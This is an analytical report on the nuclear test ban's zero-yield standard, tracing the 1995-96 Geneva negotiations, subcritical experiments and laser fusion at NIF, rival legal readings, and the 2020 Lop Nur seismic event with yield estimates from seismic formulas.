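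### The nuclear powers accept zero

In March 1995 Australia proposed the wording that all five nuclear powers eventually accepted, a ban on "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", the phrase from the 1963 treaty. According to ACRONYM's 1995 report, delegations first thought this broad enough to allow low-yield tests. Britain endorsed the wording on 6 April, but Weston added that the ban should not stop the nuclear powers from keeping their weapons safe and reliable. Listeners took this as a reference to hydronuclear experiments.

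France moved first. On 9 August a foreign ministry spokesman said in a radio interview that France would accept the Australian text, and confirmed "zero" when asked about hydronuclear tests. The next day Ambassador Gérard Errera told the conference that France envisaged a "truly comprehensive prohibition". But a senior French official later told Johnson that the statement had not been intended to give up very small hydronuclear tests.

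Clinton announced on 11 August that the United States would support "a true zero yield ban", and France confirmed on 16 August that it meant the same. Clinton attached six conditions, called safeguards, which the U.S. Senate's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty* (1997) reprints. They included continued weapons research without explosions and the ability to resume testing. Under the sixth, the president would be prepared to withdraw from the treaty if officials could no longer certify an essential type of warhead without a test.

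Britain had little choice but to follow, because it had no test site of its own and depended on the one in Nevada. On 14 September Weston told the conference that the treaty should permit no weapon test explosion involving "any release of nuclear energy, no matter how small". Five months earlier he had endorsed the same treaty text while trying to keep small experiments permitted.

Russian diplomats complained that the United States had given them less than a day's notice. Clinton announced on 23 October, with President Yeltsin beside him, that both countries supported zero yield. ACRONYM reported this as a Russian commitment, but its next report noted that Russia had not yet endorsed the idea on its own behalf. Ambassador Grigori Berdennikov formally endorsed it for Russia on 14 May 1996, saying that the treaty would ban every nuclear explosion "without any 'thresholds'".

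On 28 March 1996, China withdrew its phrase about the release of nuclear energy because there seemed by then to be a common understanding that the Australian text meant zero yield. China believed that the remaining text already ruled out a threshold, so the withdrawal does not show that it agreed to allow small releases.

The five powers used different formulas. Clinton referred to yield, Weston to any release of energy in a test explosion, and Berdennikov to thresholds. None of their statements, as Johnson quotes them, mentions criticality (k = 1), the basis of the usual reading of zero yield today. Under all these formulas, a hydronuclear test explosion of one kilogram is unlawful, but they do not clearly draw the line at criticality.

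### The last dispute over peaceful explosions

China still wanted the treaty to allow peaceful nuclear explosions. Its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous country with little energy and few minerals per person could not give up a potentially useful technology forever. China proposed that only the nuclear powers should carry out such explosions, under strict international control. India replied with an amendment that extended the right to any state that had already conducted one. This would have covered India, which described its 1974 explosion as peaceful.

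Iran suggested letting the treaty's members approve a peaceful explosion in exceptional cases by a four-fifths vote. The idea attracted support until campaigners pointed out that it might give weapon laboratories a reason to keep designing devices. A rule based on purpose would also have been very hard to enforce, since a device built for peaceful use could also serve as a bomb.

In June China accepted a temporary ban, and Canada helped it draft a compromise. Article I prohibits peaceful explosions, but a state may ask a review conference, normally held ten years after the treaty enters into force, to consider permitting them. The conference would have to agree by consensus, and the members would then have to amend the treaty with no votes against. The United States could therefore block such a change alone, as the State Department noted in its analysis.

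India blocked the consensus that the conference needed to adopt the finished treaty. One of its objections was that the treaty did not commit the nuclear powers to eliminating their weapons within a set time. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, with 5 abstentions.

### The American case against a definition

Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate in September 1997 with a State Department article-by-article analysis. The accompanying letter said that the treaty would prohibit every nuclear explosion, "however small". According to the analysis, as FAS reproduces it, the United States decided at the start of the negotiations that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably be problematic, though the analysis does not name the problems.

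The timing of that decision weakens the official explanation. At the start of the talks the United States still wanted to conduct tests with yields of up to 1.8 kilograms, so it cannot have left out a definition to protect a zero-yield ban. Johnson's explanation, that the ambiguity left room for small tests, fits this timing better. After August 1995 the United States no longer needed the ambiguity for hydronuclear tests, but it had other activities to protect.

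The analysis lists these activities as examples of what the treaty permits:

- computer modeling of weapons;
- experiments with fast burst or pulse reactors, and with machines that deliver short, powerful electrical pulses;
- laser fusion and similar experiments;
- research on the properties of materials, including high explosives and fissile materials;
- hydrodynamic experiments, which study how materials flow under explosive pressure, including subcritical experiments with fissile material;
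- the operation of power reactors, research reactors and particle accelerators.

Some of these release nuclear energy but are not explosions on the American reading. The analysis also describes the list as incomplete. The United States could therefore defend a new kind of experiment without amending anything, but another government could do the same for an experiment that American officials considered a test.

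The examples do not follow from a single rule. The analysis permits experiments that use chemical explosive on fissile material if they stay subcritical, meaning that no self-sustaining chain reaction occurs. For laser fusion, it relies on a 1975 American statement to an NPT conference about fuel pellets so small that a vessel could contain their energy without being destroyed.

The State Department also concluded that the treaty allows states to design, produce and repair nuclear weapons, and to prepare for an explosion. The conference's rejection of the German and Swedish proposal to ban preparations supports that last point. The United States had opposed the proposal partly to keep its own ability to resume testing.

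According to the analysis, all negotiating parties clearly understood from Clinton's August 1995 announcement that the United States would continue such work. In the safeguards, Clinton promised only "a broad range of effective and continuing experimental programs" and did not describe the programs. Delegations learned of the planned subcritical experiments that autumn, and Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticized them early in 1996. The delegations knew about the plans before the text was final, but that does not show that they had agreed to them.

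### What other definitions would have covered

The best argument for leaving "explosion" undefined is that the obvious definitions would have misclassified some cases. The table compares three of them with the treaty as the United States reads it. The first prohibits explosions with a nuclear yield above 1.8 kilograms, the second uses India's clause on energy release, and the third prohibits any fissile material from exceeding k = 1, counting only the neutrons that fission releases immediately.

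| Activity | Treaty, on the American reading | Limit of 1.8 kg | India's energy clause | No k above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor in normal operation | allowed | allowed | banned if read literally | allowed |
| Pulsed research reactor | allowed | allowed | banned if read literally | banned |
| Subcritical experiment | allowed | allowed | banned | allowed |
| Hydronuclear experiment past k = 1, yield 100 g | banned | allowed | banned | banned |
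| Laser fusion experiment with a very small yield | allowed | allowed | banned | allowed |
| Pure fusion explosion of one ton, if someone could build the device | banned | banned | banned | allowed |

A numerical limit would have given only one wrong result in the table, but a serious one, because it would have permitted the experiments that many non-nuclear states most wanted to stop, including any like those at Los Alamos in 1960 and 1961. Laboratories could also have exceeded the limit by accident, as they had in some earlier safety tests.

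The limit would have spared governments from arguing about whether a release of energy equal to a few grams of TNT was an explosion, because it would have allowed the release either way. But inspectors would have found the limit hard to enforce. Johnson notes that preparations for a hydronuclear experiment at a test site can look like those for a larger underground test. The drafters also could not have dropped the word "explosion" and limited energy alone, because a power reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat releases as much energy as 1.8 kilograms of TNT every 2.5 milliseconds.

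India's clause would have stopped hydronuclear experiments, but it would also have covered activities that nobody at the conference wanted to ban. Engineers assemble fissile material when they load fuel into a reactor, and "other means" could include the crane they use to do it. Without those words, the Natural Resources Defense Council's version would not have covered reactors or laser fusion. It would still have prohibited subcritical experiments, because compression increases the number of fissions even when the chain reaction dies out. That was an advantage for states that wanted to end weapons research.

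A criticality clause comes closest to the present understanding of zero yield for experiments with fissile material. Used alone, it would have banned pulsed reactors and allowed pure fusion bombs to explode. Fusion fuel has no neutron chain reaction of the kind that k measures, so the clause would not have covered it.

Drafters could have fixed these faults by keeping the general ban on explosions and adding that it includes any experiment in which chemical explosive drives fissile material past k = 1. This would have explicitly banned hydronuclear experiments, allowed pulsed reactors and subcritical experiments, and left fusion explosions covered by the general ban. It would not have settled laser fusion or made small tests easier to detect. But a partial definition was possible, so the faults of the simplest formulas do not justify having no definition.

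The diplomatic argument against any definition was stronger. According to ACRONYM's 1995 report, some negotiators thought that trying to define "explosion" could be counterproductive. The five powers had failed for more than a year to agree on permitted yields, and a technical definition might have reopened that dispute and delayed the treaty past its 1996 target. Each power could instead accept the phrase from 1963 and add a statement of its own.

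### What the record counts for in law

The treaty does not contain the shared understanding of zero yield. Its annexes list states, and its protocol deals with verification. The evidence for the understanding is mainly in the records of the Conference on Disarmament, which include statements by Errera (10 August 1995), Weston (14 September 1995), Sha (28 March 1996) and Berdennikov (14 May 1996). The United States circulated Clinton's announcement as a conference document on 17 August 1995. The State Department's analysis came a year after the treaty opened for signature and records how one government understood the treaty.

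Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out the usual rules for interpreting treaties. The International Court of Justice treats them as customary law, so they also apply to countries such as the United States that have not ratified the convention. An interpreter starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose. A special meaning applies only if someone can establish that the parties intended it. The ordinary meaning of "nuclear explosion" leaves it unclear whether the test ban covers the smallest experiments.

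The treaty's context would include any agreement that all the parties made in connection with it, and any document from one party that the others accepted as related to it. Clinton's announcement fits neither description well. When the American ambassador, Stephen Ledogar, presented it on 17 August, he called the safeguards internal considerations that "require no action by the Conference". The United States can hardly claim that other states formally accepted these conditions when it had told them that no action was needed.

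Negotiating history ranks lower, but under Article 32 an interpreter may use it to confirm a meaning, or to determine one if the text is ambiguous or leads to an absurd result. The phrase "nuclear explosion" is ambiguous at very low yields, so an interpreter can use the record of the talks to determine its meaning there. That record strongly supports a ban without a threshold, because all five nuclear powers publicly accepted such a ban.

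The record is less clear about experiments that are not explosions in the everyday sense. The conference did not adopt the Indian and Indonesian drafts, which suggests that the treaty does not prohibit subcritical experiments or computer simulation. But delegations objected to those drafts for several reasons, so the drafts' failure does not prove that every state accepted all the activities they would have banned. The private talks among the five powers are even weaker evidence because other governments did not take part.

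Later conduct can matter more than the negotiating record. Article 31 of the Vienna Convention requires an interpreter to take account of any later agreement between the parties about a treaty's meaning, and of practice in applying the treaty that establishes such an agreement. This rule is hard to apply to the test ban because the convention defines a party as a state for which the treaty is in force, and the test ban is not in force for any state. Even after entry into force, one government's experiments would not establish an agreement if others objected to them. Secret experiments could not establish one either, because other states cannot accept a practice they do not know about.

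## Subcritical experiments, laser fusion and rival readings after 1996

The United States signed the test ban in September 1996 and began a series of subcritical experiments in Nevada the following year. The Livermore laboratory later built a laser that can release more nuclear energy in one shot than the amount the American delegation had asked the Geneva conference to treat as zero. The American government considers both activities lawful, but other governments and campaigners have objected to them. Some American opponents of the treaty worry instead that Russia and China interpret it more loosely than the United States does.

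### What a subcritical experiment measures

In a subcritical experiment, scientists compress plutonium with chemical explosive and measure how it moves, how dense it becomes and how evenly it closes in. They use the results to check their computer models of weapons. Since 2003 they have photographed the imploding metal with a pair of X-ray machines called Cygnus, according to *Answers from underground* (Gibson, 2025), an article from Los Alamos.

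Designers keep these experiments subcritical by using too little plutonium for a self-sustaining reaction. They must allow for compression, because the critical mass falls with the square of the density. If the critical mass of a plutonium sphere is 10 kilograms at ordinary density, it drops to 2.5 kilograms when the explosive doubles that density.

A few nuclei still split in a subcritical experiment, because plutonium gives off stray neutrons that start short chains of fission. The nuclear energy released is tiny but not zero, so American officials judge compliance by whether the chain reaction sustains itself. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the American weapons laboratories, said that its May 2024 experiment "did not form a self-sustaining, supercritical nuclear chain reaction" and so met the zero-yield standard, according to the Arms Control Association's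 *U.S. Conducts 34th Subcritical Nuclear Experiment*. This criterion permits subcritical experiments more clearly than the nuclear powers' statements at Geneva did.

The experiments take place about 300 meters underground. In the early ones, crews set off the explosive in small chambers cut into the tunnel walls, then filled each chamber with grout. They now set it off inside steel vessels and afterwards seal the vessels in a disused tunnel, so they can reuse the room.

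Two new machines will show more of the implosion. ZEUS will send a burst of neutrons through the plutonium as it implodes and record the gamma rays from the resulting fissions, which show how close the metal comes to criticality. Scorpius, an accelerator about 120 meters long, should start work in the early 2030s. It will take four X-ray images near the end of an implosion, and Gibson reports that scientists will be able to use it on full weapon assemblies. If the United States were willing to share the data, ZEUS could in principle also help it show visitors that an experiment had stayed subcritical.

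The United States held 28 subcritical experiments between 1997 and August 2014, according to a 2016 Congressional Research Service review. Britain took part in two of them, in 2002 and 2006. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA completes subcritical experiment at PULSE facility in Nevada* (2024) dates the 34th to 14 May 2024. It was still the latest publicly known experiment in November 2025, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory planned another for early 2026.

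Much less is public about the Russian and Chinese programs. Press reports between 1998 and 2000 described Russian subcritical experiments, and Russia's atomic energy ministry confirmed that some had taken place at Novaya Zemlya and said they were lawful. China has said little about its activities at its Lop Nur test site, except that it observes its moratorium. The Arms Control Association notes that both countries continue weapons-related work at their old test sites.

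The line between an experiment and a test also mattered in American law. A 1992 act prohibited any "underground test of nuclear weapons" after 30 September 1996 unless a foreign state tested after that date (Congressional Research Service, 2025). No state did so until India in May 1998. The first subcritical experiments took place before then, while the prohibition still applied, and were lawful only because the government did not count them as tests.

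### The objection from the treaty's purpose

Governments objected to the American plans before the treaty text was final. In January 1996 India's ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, told the Geneva conference that using innovative technologies to develop new warheads or refine old ones would go against the spirit of the test ban. Pakistan's ambassador, Munir Akram, said that "zero yield and no-yield tests" had to be compatible with the treaty's basic aims, which he took to include ending qualitative improvements in nuclear weapons. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) records both speeches. When the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty that September, one of the main criticisms was that it did not ban non-explosive testing.

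The objection has some support in the treaty's preamble, which includes the aim of restraining the development of nuclear weapons. If a laboratory can improve weapons without an explosion, it works against that aim while complying with Article I. A signatory's duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose might then seem to cover subcritical experiments too.

The usual reply is that the treaty bans explosions but not other weapons research. The negotiating record supports this, because the conference did not adopt the Indian and Indonesian drafts that would have prohibited more. India did win one addition, a requirement that the treaty's review conference consider whether states are achieving the aims in the preamble. Critics can object to the experiments there once the treaty is in force, but the requirement does not make the experiments unlawful.

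In January 1996 John Holum, head of the US arms control agency, defended the ban on more practical grounds. He told the conference that without explosions the nuclear powers could not confidently pursue X-ray lasers driven by a nuclear blast, weapons that enhance radiation or electromagnetic pulses, or very small "mini-nukes". On this view, the ban still restricts new weapons even if experiments that don't count as nuclear explosions continue.

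Later American work supports Holum only in part. Scientists at Los Alamos now use subcritical experiments to evaluate new designs, and the experiment planned for early 2026 was to test a primary that one of the laboratory's designers had drawn up. The treaty therefore does not stop all design work. But scientists also compare the new data with results from tests before 1992, according to Exchange Monitor. They therefore learn most about designs similar to those already exploded, which makes it more plausible that the treaty restrains entirely new kinds of weapon.

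This reliance on old data also supports India's complaint that the treaty preserved a discriminatory status quo, because a ban on explosions alone hinders the states that have already tested the most devices least. The 2016 Congressional review lists 1,030 American nuclear tests, 715 Soviet, 210 French, 45 British and 45 Chinese. The United States therefore has far more data than China against which to check its computer models.

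### Laser fusion above the old limit

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams at a target holding a small capsule of deuterium and tritium. The beams produce X-rays, which compress and heat the fuel until its nuclei fuse. In December 2022 the facility released 3.15 MJ of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser energy, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. This was the first time such an experiment had produced more energy than the laser delivered to the target.

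The record fusion yield is 8.6 MJ, from a shot on 7 April 2025 that used 2.08 MJ of laser energy, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026). The capsule had a new kind of shell in which the amount of tungsten varied gradually, whereas older shells had a distinct tungsten layer. This seems to keep shell material from mixing with the fuel. A Russian news article about the design, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026) ("Scientists increase the fusion yield at NIF 2.2 times"), still gives 8.6 MJ as the record. The facility has since limited its laser to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging the optics, according to its director's February 2026 presentation, *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026).

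The next table compares these yields with the 4 pounds of TNT, or 7.6 MJ, that the United States wanted the test ban to count as zero. The figure for July 2023 comes from the technology site TechSpot, and the plans come from Brunton.

| Shot or plan | Fusion yield | TNT equivalent | Relative to 4 lb of TNT |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 3.15 MJ | 0.75 kg | 41% |
| July 2023 | 3.88 MJ | 0.93 kg | 51% |
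| February 2024 | 5.2 MJ | 1.2 kg | 68% |
| April 2025 | 8.6 MJ | 2.1 kg | 113% |
| NIF after an upgrade, from 2032 | over 30 MJ | over 7 kg | about 4 times |
| Possible successor in the 2040s | over 200 MJ | over 48 kg | about 26 times |

The April 2025 shot released 13 percent more energy than the proposed limit and about eleven times as much as the largest Los Alamos hydronuclear experiment. The possible successor would exceed even the 45 kilograms that Britain wanted to allow. The limit concerned assemblies of plutonium and explosive that resembled weapons, so a laser shot of equal energy does not provide equal military knowledge. But if yield alone defined a nuclear explosion, any ban on the Los Alamos experiments would also cover these laser shots.

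One justification for the difference is that fusion has no neutron chain reaction, which is what k measures, so a rule against supercritical chain reactions does not apply to it. People also call ignition "self-sustaining", but they mean that energy from the first reactions heats the surrounding fuel and causes more fusion. The justification would also permit a pure fusion bomb, a weakness it shares with a criticality clause.

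The State Department's analysis of the test ban relies instead on the American statement to the 1975 NPT review conference. The NPT forbids most of its members to acquire any "nuclear explosive device", and governments wanted to know whether this covered laser fusion experiments. The United States answered that it did not, because a suitable vessel could contain the energy of the tiny fuel pellets.

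Makhijani and Zerriffi rejected this reasoning in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* (1998), arguing that NIF's planned ignition shots would be small thermonuclear explosions and that the test ban prohibits nuclear explosions of any size. Both were at the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research, a US group critical of the weapons program. The 1975 statement also has limited authority over the test ban, because it interpreted a different phrase in a different treaty, two decades before the nuclear powers gave up small yields.

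Containment does not distinguish subcritical from hydronuclear experiments either. The steel vessels in Nevada already withstand the chemical explosive in a subcritical experiment, and they could presumably withstand a nuclear yield equivalent to a few more grams of TNT. But a contained hydronuclear experiment would still be unlawful under the zero-yield reading. The 1975 criterion also sets no upper limit on energy, so it would allow larger shots in stronger vessels.

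A better distinction is the equipment. NIF needs a laser the size of a building to ignite a tiny capsule, and no army could deliver that as a bomb. A hydronuclear experiment uses chemical explosive and fissile metal, as a weapon does. Governments might therefore reasonably treat the two differently, but neither the test ban nor the 1975 statement makes portability the criterion. If someone ignited fusion fuel with chemical explosive alone, the States Parties would need another argument to ban it.

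NIF serves both weapons work and basic science, so its purpose does not settle its status under the test ban. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) describes NIF's task as replicating the conditions of a nuclear detonation in place of underground tests. On 1 October 2025, scientists there exposed gram-sized plutonium samples from an old warhead core and a newly made one to neutrons from a 3.6 MJ fusion shot. They wanted to learn how a warhead would withstand a nearby nuclear explosion. The neutrons would have split some plutonium nuclei, but the samples were far too small for a self-sustaining chain reaction. Other scientists use NIF to study white dwarf stars and the matter around black holes.

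### Whether all states accept zero yield

Clinton sent the test ban to the U.S. Senate in 1997, but Jesse Helms, the chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, called it "scarcely more than a sham" and would not consider it. In the autumn of 1999 the Republican leadership suddenly agreed to a few days of hearings followed by a vote. The treaty needed 67 votes, and its supporters soon saw that they would lose. Members of both parties tried to postpone the vote, but several senators refused. The Senate rejected the treaty on 13 October by 51 votes to 48, with one senator voting "present".

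Opponents mainly doubted that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without tests or detect cheating by others. Some also questioned whether Russia had accepted the same prohibition. Press reports since 1996 had suggested that Russia was conducting low-yield tests at Novaya Zemlya, although other reports said American reviews had identified the events as earthquakes. If Russia understood the treaty to allow small yields, it could lawfully continue such tests while the United States could not.

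Stephen Ledogar, who had led the American delegation in Geneva, testified at a Senate hearing on 7 October 1999 that Russia and the other nuclear powers had committed themselves to ban hydronuclear experiments, however small their yield, and to permit explosive experiments that stay below criticality. The public statements from Geneva had been less precise about this line. Ledogar had taken part in the private talks among the five powers, but he was defending a treaty he had negotiated, so his testimony is better evidence of the American understanding than of the Russian one.

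Yuri Kapralov, a Foreign Ministry official, made the most specific Russian statement the following year, when Russia was preparing to ratify the treaty. He told the Russian parliament that modernizing nuclear weapons would require full-scale or hydronuclear tests that release fission energy, and that such tests would directly contradict the treaty. This is stronger evidence than Berdennikov's 1996 remark about thresholds, because Kapralov named hydronuclear tests and was explaining the obligation to his own legislators.

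The dispute returned in 2009 with the final report of the Congressional Commission on the Strategic Posture of the United States, a bipartisan panel under former Defense Secretary William Perry. Its members could not agree on whether the Senate should approve the test ban, so they set out both cases. The opponents argued that the lack of a definition allowed other countries to adopt looser readings and conduct tests with yields of hundreds of tons. They added, "Apparently Russia and possibly China are conducting low yield tests." That sentence is part of the opponents' case, though later writers sometimes cite it as the commission's finding.

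During the Obama administration, the State Department responded to the claim that Russia had never accepted a zero-yield ban with a fact sheet compiling statements by leaders and negotiators from the five nuclear powers. The department concluded that all five understood the treaty to prohibit any yield. The statements cannot show whether Russia complied with such a ban, and the United States has accused it since 2019 of failing to do so.

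Opponents of the treaty have not always distinguished disagreement over what it bans from violations of it. The 2016 Congressional review quotes a September 2011 article that accuses Russia of testing at very low yields "despite its commitment not to do so". That charge holds only if Russia accepted zero yield, whereas the commission's opponents had suggested that Russia might be using a different interpretation. Either complaint could justify distrust. A shared definition would address the difference in interpretation, but inspections would still be needed to address violations.

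The record from 1995 to 2000 makes it hard for any of the five powers to defend a hydronuclear test as lawful. States agree less about subcritical experiments. The United States and Russia treat them as permitted, but India and Pakistan opposed them, and many signatories criticized this gap in the treaty.

### What the 2017 treaty prohibits

States that wanted a broader prohibition wrote one into the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which a UN conference adopted on 7 July 2017. Under Article 1(1)(a), its parties promise never to "develop" or "test" nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices. An early draft repeated the wording of the 1963 and 1996 treaties, but the final testing clause omits the word "explosion", so one can argue that it covers subcritical experiments and computer simulations.

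The word "test" may not be enough to support that reading, since the treaty does not define it and governments had long used "nuclear test" to mean an explosion. In the law article *Remedying the limitations of the CTBT?*, Evans (2020) concludes that the treaty's ban on development covers non-explosive testing better than its ban on testing does. A subcritical experiment that helps to design a new warhead is part of developing a weapon, whether or not anyone calls it a test. Experiments that only monitor aging warheads are harder to count as development, but a party would have little reason to conduct them, because the treaty also forbids it to possess nuclear weapons.

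Because the 2017 treaty bans development, applying it depends on identifying an experiment's purpose rather than on defining an explosion. A shot at NIF for astronomers could be lawful under the treaty while a similar shot for warhead designers was not, and an inspector might see no difference. The United States is not bound by the treaty, which entered into force in January 2021 without any nuclear-armed state. The wording can still matter to the parties, because they also promise not to assist anyone in a prohibited activity. If a party's scientists supplied instruments for a foreign laser, that party would have to decide whether they were helping to develop a weapon.

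## Accusations of low-yield testing, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019 American officials have accused Russia, and later China, of nuclear tests too small for the treaty's monitoring network to identify. Both governments deny it. In February 2026 the United States gave the date of an alleged Chinese test, which let seismologists outside the government check their records. They found a signal, but it was too weak to show whether an earthquake, a chemical explosion or a nuclear test had caused it.

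### Charges without dates, 2019 to 2025

On 29 May 2019 Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, said publicly that Russia was "probably" conducting low-yield tests in breach of its moratorium. He gave no date or yield. Russia denied the charge and said it was observing both the treaty and its own moratorium. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, a study by Rodgers and Bermudez for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), treats Ashley's accusation as the start of several years of sharper American language.

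Four weeks later, a group of senior figures who advise the treaty organization responded to the reports by stressing that all signatories share the "Zero-Yield" understanding of Article I (CTBTO, 2019). The advisers could not speak for governments, so their statement is weaker evidence of a shared understanding than the declarations the nuclear powers made at Geneva. It also concerned what the treaty prohibits rather than Ashley's charge about what Russia had done.

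In its yearly report on compliance with arms control agreements, the State Department judged in August 2019 that China had "probably carried out multiple nuclear weapon-related tests or experiments in 2018" (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, Arms Control Association). The department did not conclude that China had broken its commitments. The phrase "tests or experiments" could also cover subcritical experiments, which the United States considers lawful and conducts itself.

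In its 2020 report, the department also said that China had blocked the treaty organization's access to data from seismic sensors on Chinese territory, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), an analysis from the Polish research institute PISM. The department referred readers with security clearance to classified reports for more detail. Gaps in the data are reasonable grounds for suspicion but not evidence of a test.

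By 2026 American officials had made their charge against Russia more definite, saying it had conducted "supercritical nuclear weapons tests". Under the zero-yield reading, the treaty bans any test that is supercritical. But the officials have not published the date, place or yield of any Russian test, so nobody outside the government can check the claim.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would start testing its nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. He said he did not want it to be the only country not testing. According to the Russian newspaper Moskovsky Komsomolets, he said that Russia and China were testing without talking about it, and that North Korea and Pakistan were testing too.

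Energy Secretary Chris Wright, whose department runs the weapons laboratories, gave a narrower explanation three days later. He told Fox News that the planned tests were "system tests" and "noncritical explosions", which would check parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. The United States already did such work, so by Wright's account the order changed little.

In February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, explained the phrase differently. He told the Conference on Disarmament that Trump had been referring to Russian and Chinese tests that violated their moratoria on "yield-producing nuclear tests" (DiNanno 2026, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*). If "equal" means matching these alleged tests, the United States would also have to conduct supercritical tests, and would break the limit it accuses Russia and China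 of breaking.

The two explanations are hard to reconcile, and the administration has not said which one its plans are based on. As of autumn 2026, it had not made clear whether it would resume explosive tests, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar* ("American nuclear test move! They set it off 300 meters underground"). In November 2025, President Putin responded to Trump's announcement by asking his officials for proposals on possible preparations for Russian tests. He also repeated that Russia was keeping to its obligations under the test ban.

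### The charge against China

According to Liang, DiNanno's February speech was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the test ban. DiNanno said that China had carried out nuclear explosive tests, including a "yield producing" one on 22 June 2020, and was preparing for others with "designated yields in the hundreds of tons". He also said that China had hidden its activities by decoupling, or setting off explosions in large underground cavities to muffle their seismic signals.

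DiNanno said China was preparing tests with yields in the "hundreds of tons", but he did not give a yield for the 2020 event. His colleague Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, later declined to estimate one.

Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty organization, answered the same day. He said the monitoring system could detect tests of about 500 tons and above, and that it had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion" (CTBTO's statement of 6 February). Later, more detailed analysis had not changed that finding.

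China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, said on 11 February that the organization's finding "fully demonstrates" that the accusation was groundless, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). He restated China's support for the treaty and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests. But the finding could not prove the accusation groundless, because a network that identifies explosions from about 500 tons cannot rule out one of five tons.

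### The signal of 22 June 2020

Yeaw gave further details on 17 February at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank. A station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 720 kilometers away, which Yeaw placed at Lop Nur. According to NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026), he saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion. Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* quotes him as saying the data were not consistent with mining blasts and "entirely not consistent with an earthquake".

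Seismologists can often tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing compressional and shear waves. An explosion pushes rock outward in all directions, which produces mostly compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other, which produces stronger shear waves. Mining blasts can be harder to rule out, but quarry crews usually set off their charges in a rapid sequence, so a single sharp blast would be unusual.

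NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found the signal in its own analysis. The compressional waves were strong compared with the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But NORSAR warned that natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told NPR that he could neither confirm nor deny a nuclear test.

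The treaty organization re-examined its data, and in a second statement on 17 February, Floyd said that the network had detected "two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart", beginning at 9:18 UTC. Both were far below the 500-ton level, so their cause could not be established with confidence from these data alone (CTBTO's statement of 17 February). The two statements are compatible if the first concerned events large enough for the network to identify, but the second removes most of the support that Li had drawn from the first.

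A second event complicates Yeaw's description of a single explosion. The roof of an underground cavity can collapse soon after a blast and cause another small tremor, but two earthquakes can also occur in quick succession, as Law in Action's *Can it Be An Earthquake?* notes. The coordinates that Floyd gave for the two events are about 60 kilometers apart. If they are correct, the second event could not have been the collapse of a cavity created by the first. The coordinates also put both events more than 100 kilometers from the former test site, according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

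Neither inference is secure, because seismologists cannot locate such weak events precisely. NORSAR made the same point about its own result. The uncertainty also affects the American claim that the signal came from Lop Nur.

### From magnitude to yield

Seismologists estimate the yield of an explosion with formulas that they have fitted to past tests of known size. The American seismologist John Murphy derived one for the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan, where the rock is hard and transmits waves well:

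m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y,

where m is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons of an explosion in close contact with the surrounding rock. For a magnitude of 2.75 this gives

log₁₀ Y = (2.75 − 4.45) / 0.75 ≈ −2.27,

so Y is about 0.0054 kilotons, or 5.4 tons. Murphy's formula for Nevada, where the ground absorbs more of the energy, is m = 3.92 + 0.81 log₁₀ Y, and it gives 36 tons for the same magnitude. Dando's own estimate for an unmuffled explosion was "perhaps tens of tons".

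A cavity changes the result because less of the explosion's energy passes into the rock. According to Liang's summary of the National Research Council's 2012 review, the largest reduction on record was a factor of 70, for a test in salt, and the Council expected a factor of 20 to 40 in harder rock. The next table multiplies the two estimates by these factors.

| Assumption about the cavity | Yield with the Kazakhstan formula | Yield with the Nevada formula |
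|---|---|---|
| No muffling | 5.4 tons | 36 tons |
| Factor of 20 | 110 tons | 720 tons |
| Factor of 40 | 220 tons | 1,400 tons |
| Factor of 70 | 380 tons | 2,500 tons |

The same signal could therefore come from an explosion of anywhere from about 5 to 2,500 tons. The upper end of that range depends on two assumptions that fit Lop Nur badly, since China carried out its past tests there in granite and other hard rock. Rodgers and Bermudez consider the area suited to muffling because it lies by a salt lake, but that does not show that the alleged test took place in salt. With the Kazakhstan formula and the factors for hard rock, the estimate is roughly 110 to 220 tons.

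Even these figures are rough, because Murphy fitted his formulas to much larger explosions and Yeaw's magnitude may not be on exactly the scale the formulas use. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would change the estimated yield by a factor of about 2.5.

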